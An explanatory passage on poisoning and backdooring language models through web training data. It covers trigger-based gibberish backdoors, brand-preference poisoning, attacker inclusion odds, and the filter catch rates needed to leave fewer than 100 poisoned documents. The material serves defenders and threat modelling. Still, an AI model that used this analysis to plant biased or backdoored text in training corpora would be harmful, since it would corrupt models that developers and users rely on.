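An attacker can buy advertisements on thousands of sites without adding any text to a training corpus. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertisers' text in any of them, because browsers load advertisements separately from the page.

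### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement praising the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. Every model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same poisoned share meant more poisoned tokens for a larger model. The table pairs runs with similar numbers of poisoned tokens but a tenfold difference in share.

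| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The effect follows the number of poisoned tokens much more closely than their share. This is surprising for an attack without a trigger, since clean text also discusses these companies. Perhaps few clean pages compare the two rivals directly, so little contradicts the poison. The larger model may also learn more from each example, which would hide some of the effect of dilution. Clean instruction tuning removed most of the effect. In the largest model (1.3 billion parameters), the increase fell from 11–19 points to 2–3 points.

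Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, gibberish survived in 1.2% of them and a trigger string in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing therefore works best against the gibberish backdoor, the attack with the strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant. It offers much less protection against false or biased claims in ordinary prose.

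### How much the constant number helps an attacker

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gets easier as models grow. A larger corpus draws on more sources, which gives an attacker more places to plant text, while the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes. Anthropic described the result as less useful to attackers than it might seem. It argued that attackers' main difficulty was getting any chosen text into the training data, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always have made that page longer.

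Both arguments depend on the chance p that a planted document reaches the corpus. An attacker has to make about k/p attempts to place k documents. Souly and colleagues inserted their poison directly, so their experiments don't measure p. If a developer expands a corpus by crawling more sites or loosening its filters, p probably rises. If the developer repeats existing text, the attacker gains no new places to plant poison, but the model trains more often on any poison already there. Buying licensed books or filtering more strictly would lower p.

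Anthropic's argument is convincing for an attacker at either extreme. Someone who can't get any documents into the corpus gains nothing from needing fewer, and someone with a guaranteed page of unlimited length gains little. The argument is weaker for an attacker with many unreliable routes, such as comment sections, where nobody can post hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. For this attacker, needing a constant number of documents rather than a share of the corpus could make an impractical attack feasible. At a success rate of 0.13%, placing 250 documents takes about 190,000 attempts, while placing 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus, or about 155,000 documents, would take nearly 120 million.

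Anthropic also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poison first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. That advantage is smaller if the developer doesn't know what to look for.

### Documents, tokens or training steps

Whether one page of 420,000 tokens is equivalent to 250 separate documents depends on how the developer prepares the data. With sequences of 2,048 tokens and batches of 1,024 sequences, the page fills about 205 sequences. If the developer shuffles these throughout the corpus, the poison appears in about 205 different batches, much as it would with separate documents. If the sequences stay together, they all fit in one batch, and training updates the model's parameters on them only once.

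Souly and colleagues suspect that a model may have to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. If so, one long poisoned page could be much less effective than the same number of tokens spread over many pages. Filters that remove very long or repetitive pages might also catch it.

The main pretraining runs can't show whether poison should be counted in documents, tokens or poisoned steps, because all three increased together. At the batch size above, the largest corpus would contain about 124,000 batches, so nearly all of 250 randomly placed documents would fall in separate batches. To separate the effects of the three units, an experimenter could divide the same 420,000 tokens into 50, 250 or 1,000 documents and vary how many share a batch.

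For now, a developer can use documents as the unit for filtering, since filters usually accept or reject whole documents. But a limit of 100 documents does little to restrict an attacker unless their length is also limited.

### What a filter has to catch

If an attacker plants m documents and a filter catches a share c of them, m(1 − c) remain. In the gibberish experiments, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. Nobody tested the numbers in between, so a cautious developer would aim to leave no more than 100. That requires

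c ≥ 1 − 100/m.

| Documents planted | Share the filter must catch | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 100 |

The attack's success depends on how many documents the attacker can plant, not on the size of the corpus. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents forces the attacker to plant ten times as many, so leaving 250 in the corpus takes 2,500.

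These figures are averages, so if a filter catches each of 1,000 documents independently with a probability of 90%, more than 100 will remain almost half the time. To leave 100 or fewer in 99% of cases, the filter needs a catch rate of about 92%. Real filters also tend to catch or miss similar documents together. A filter that catches nine kinds of poison completely and misses a tenth kind entirely has a 90% catch rate on an even mixture of the ten, but an attacker who uses only the tenth kind gets every document through.

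Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes before finalising a Wikipedia snapshot would raise the share of malicious edits that editors had reversed from 50% to 90%. Out of 1,000 such edits, 100 would remain instead of 500.

A developer might instead tolerate poisoning in up to a set percentage of documents, such as 0.001%. The next table shows what this allows.

| Documents in the corpus | Poisoned documents allowed at 0.001% | Share that would leave 100 |
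|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 0.001% |
| 155 million | 1,550 | 0.000065% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 0.00001% |

The smallest corpus meets the target of 100. The other two pass the same test with far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor needed. A percentage is therefore the wrong way to specify a limit for this kind of attack, because the permitted number of poisoned documents grows with the corpus. It still suits harms that clean data dilute, such as damage to average performance. Partition-and-vote certificates avoid the problem because they give the number of changed examples a prediction can withstand.

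Checking a random sample has the same weakness. If 1% of documents are poisoned, a reviewer will find one in every 100 on average. If 250 of 155 million are poisoned, the reviewer will have to read about 620,000 on average to find one. NIST warns that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it.

An automatic filter can probably discard many clean documents by mistake without much harm to the model. An error rate of 1% on 155 million clean documents would remove 1.55 million, more than any team of reviewers could check by hand. But the loss may be uneven, and Zhang and colleagues caution that broad filters can also erase the experiences of marginalised groups.

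The target of 100 comes from one backdoor, one document format and one way of training, so it isn't a universal safety limit either. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to 90 when only the learning rate changed. A developer who adopts a numerical limit has to test it on the most harmful behaviours, using the planned training settings.

### How official documents describe the attacker

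NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in March 2025, describes an attacker who controls "a subset of the training data". It notes that attacks on generative models may need only a relatively small portion of the dataset, and that the scale and variety of web data give attackers many ways to poison it. Neither statement gives developers a number to test against, but in a NIST presentation, Apostol Vassilev said that poisoning only about 0.001% of the data can cause failures. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

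The taxonomy came out seven months before their study, but later research also uses shares. Hu and colleagues, for example, limited their attacker to 0.1% of the corpus's tokens. They also tested much smaller amounts, and they stated the size of the corpus, so readers can convert the shares into absolute numbers.

The International AI Safety Report, whose advisory panel includes representatives of 30 countries, warns in its *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) that as few as 250 malicious documents can let attackers trigger unwanted behaviour. The update's summary adds that such attacks need relatively few resources "regardless of model size". This claim fits the evidence better than a fixed percentage does, but it goes further than the experiments, which used models of up to 13 billion parameters and planted simple behaviours.

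Bengio and colleagues also suggest that poisoning could take far fewer resources than building and maintaining robust defences. That is plausible if the attacker mainly has to write 250 documents. But Graf and colleagues estimate that getting that many comments into a corpus could take 100,000 to a million attempts, so a realistic threat model should include the attacker's chance of inclusion as well as the number of documents.
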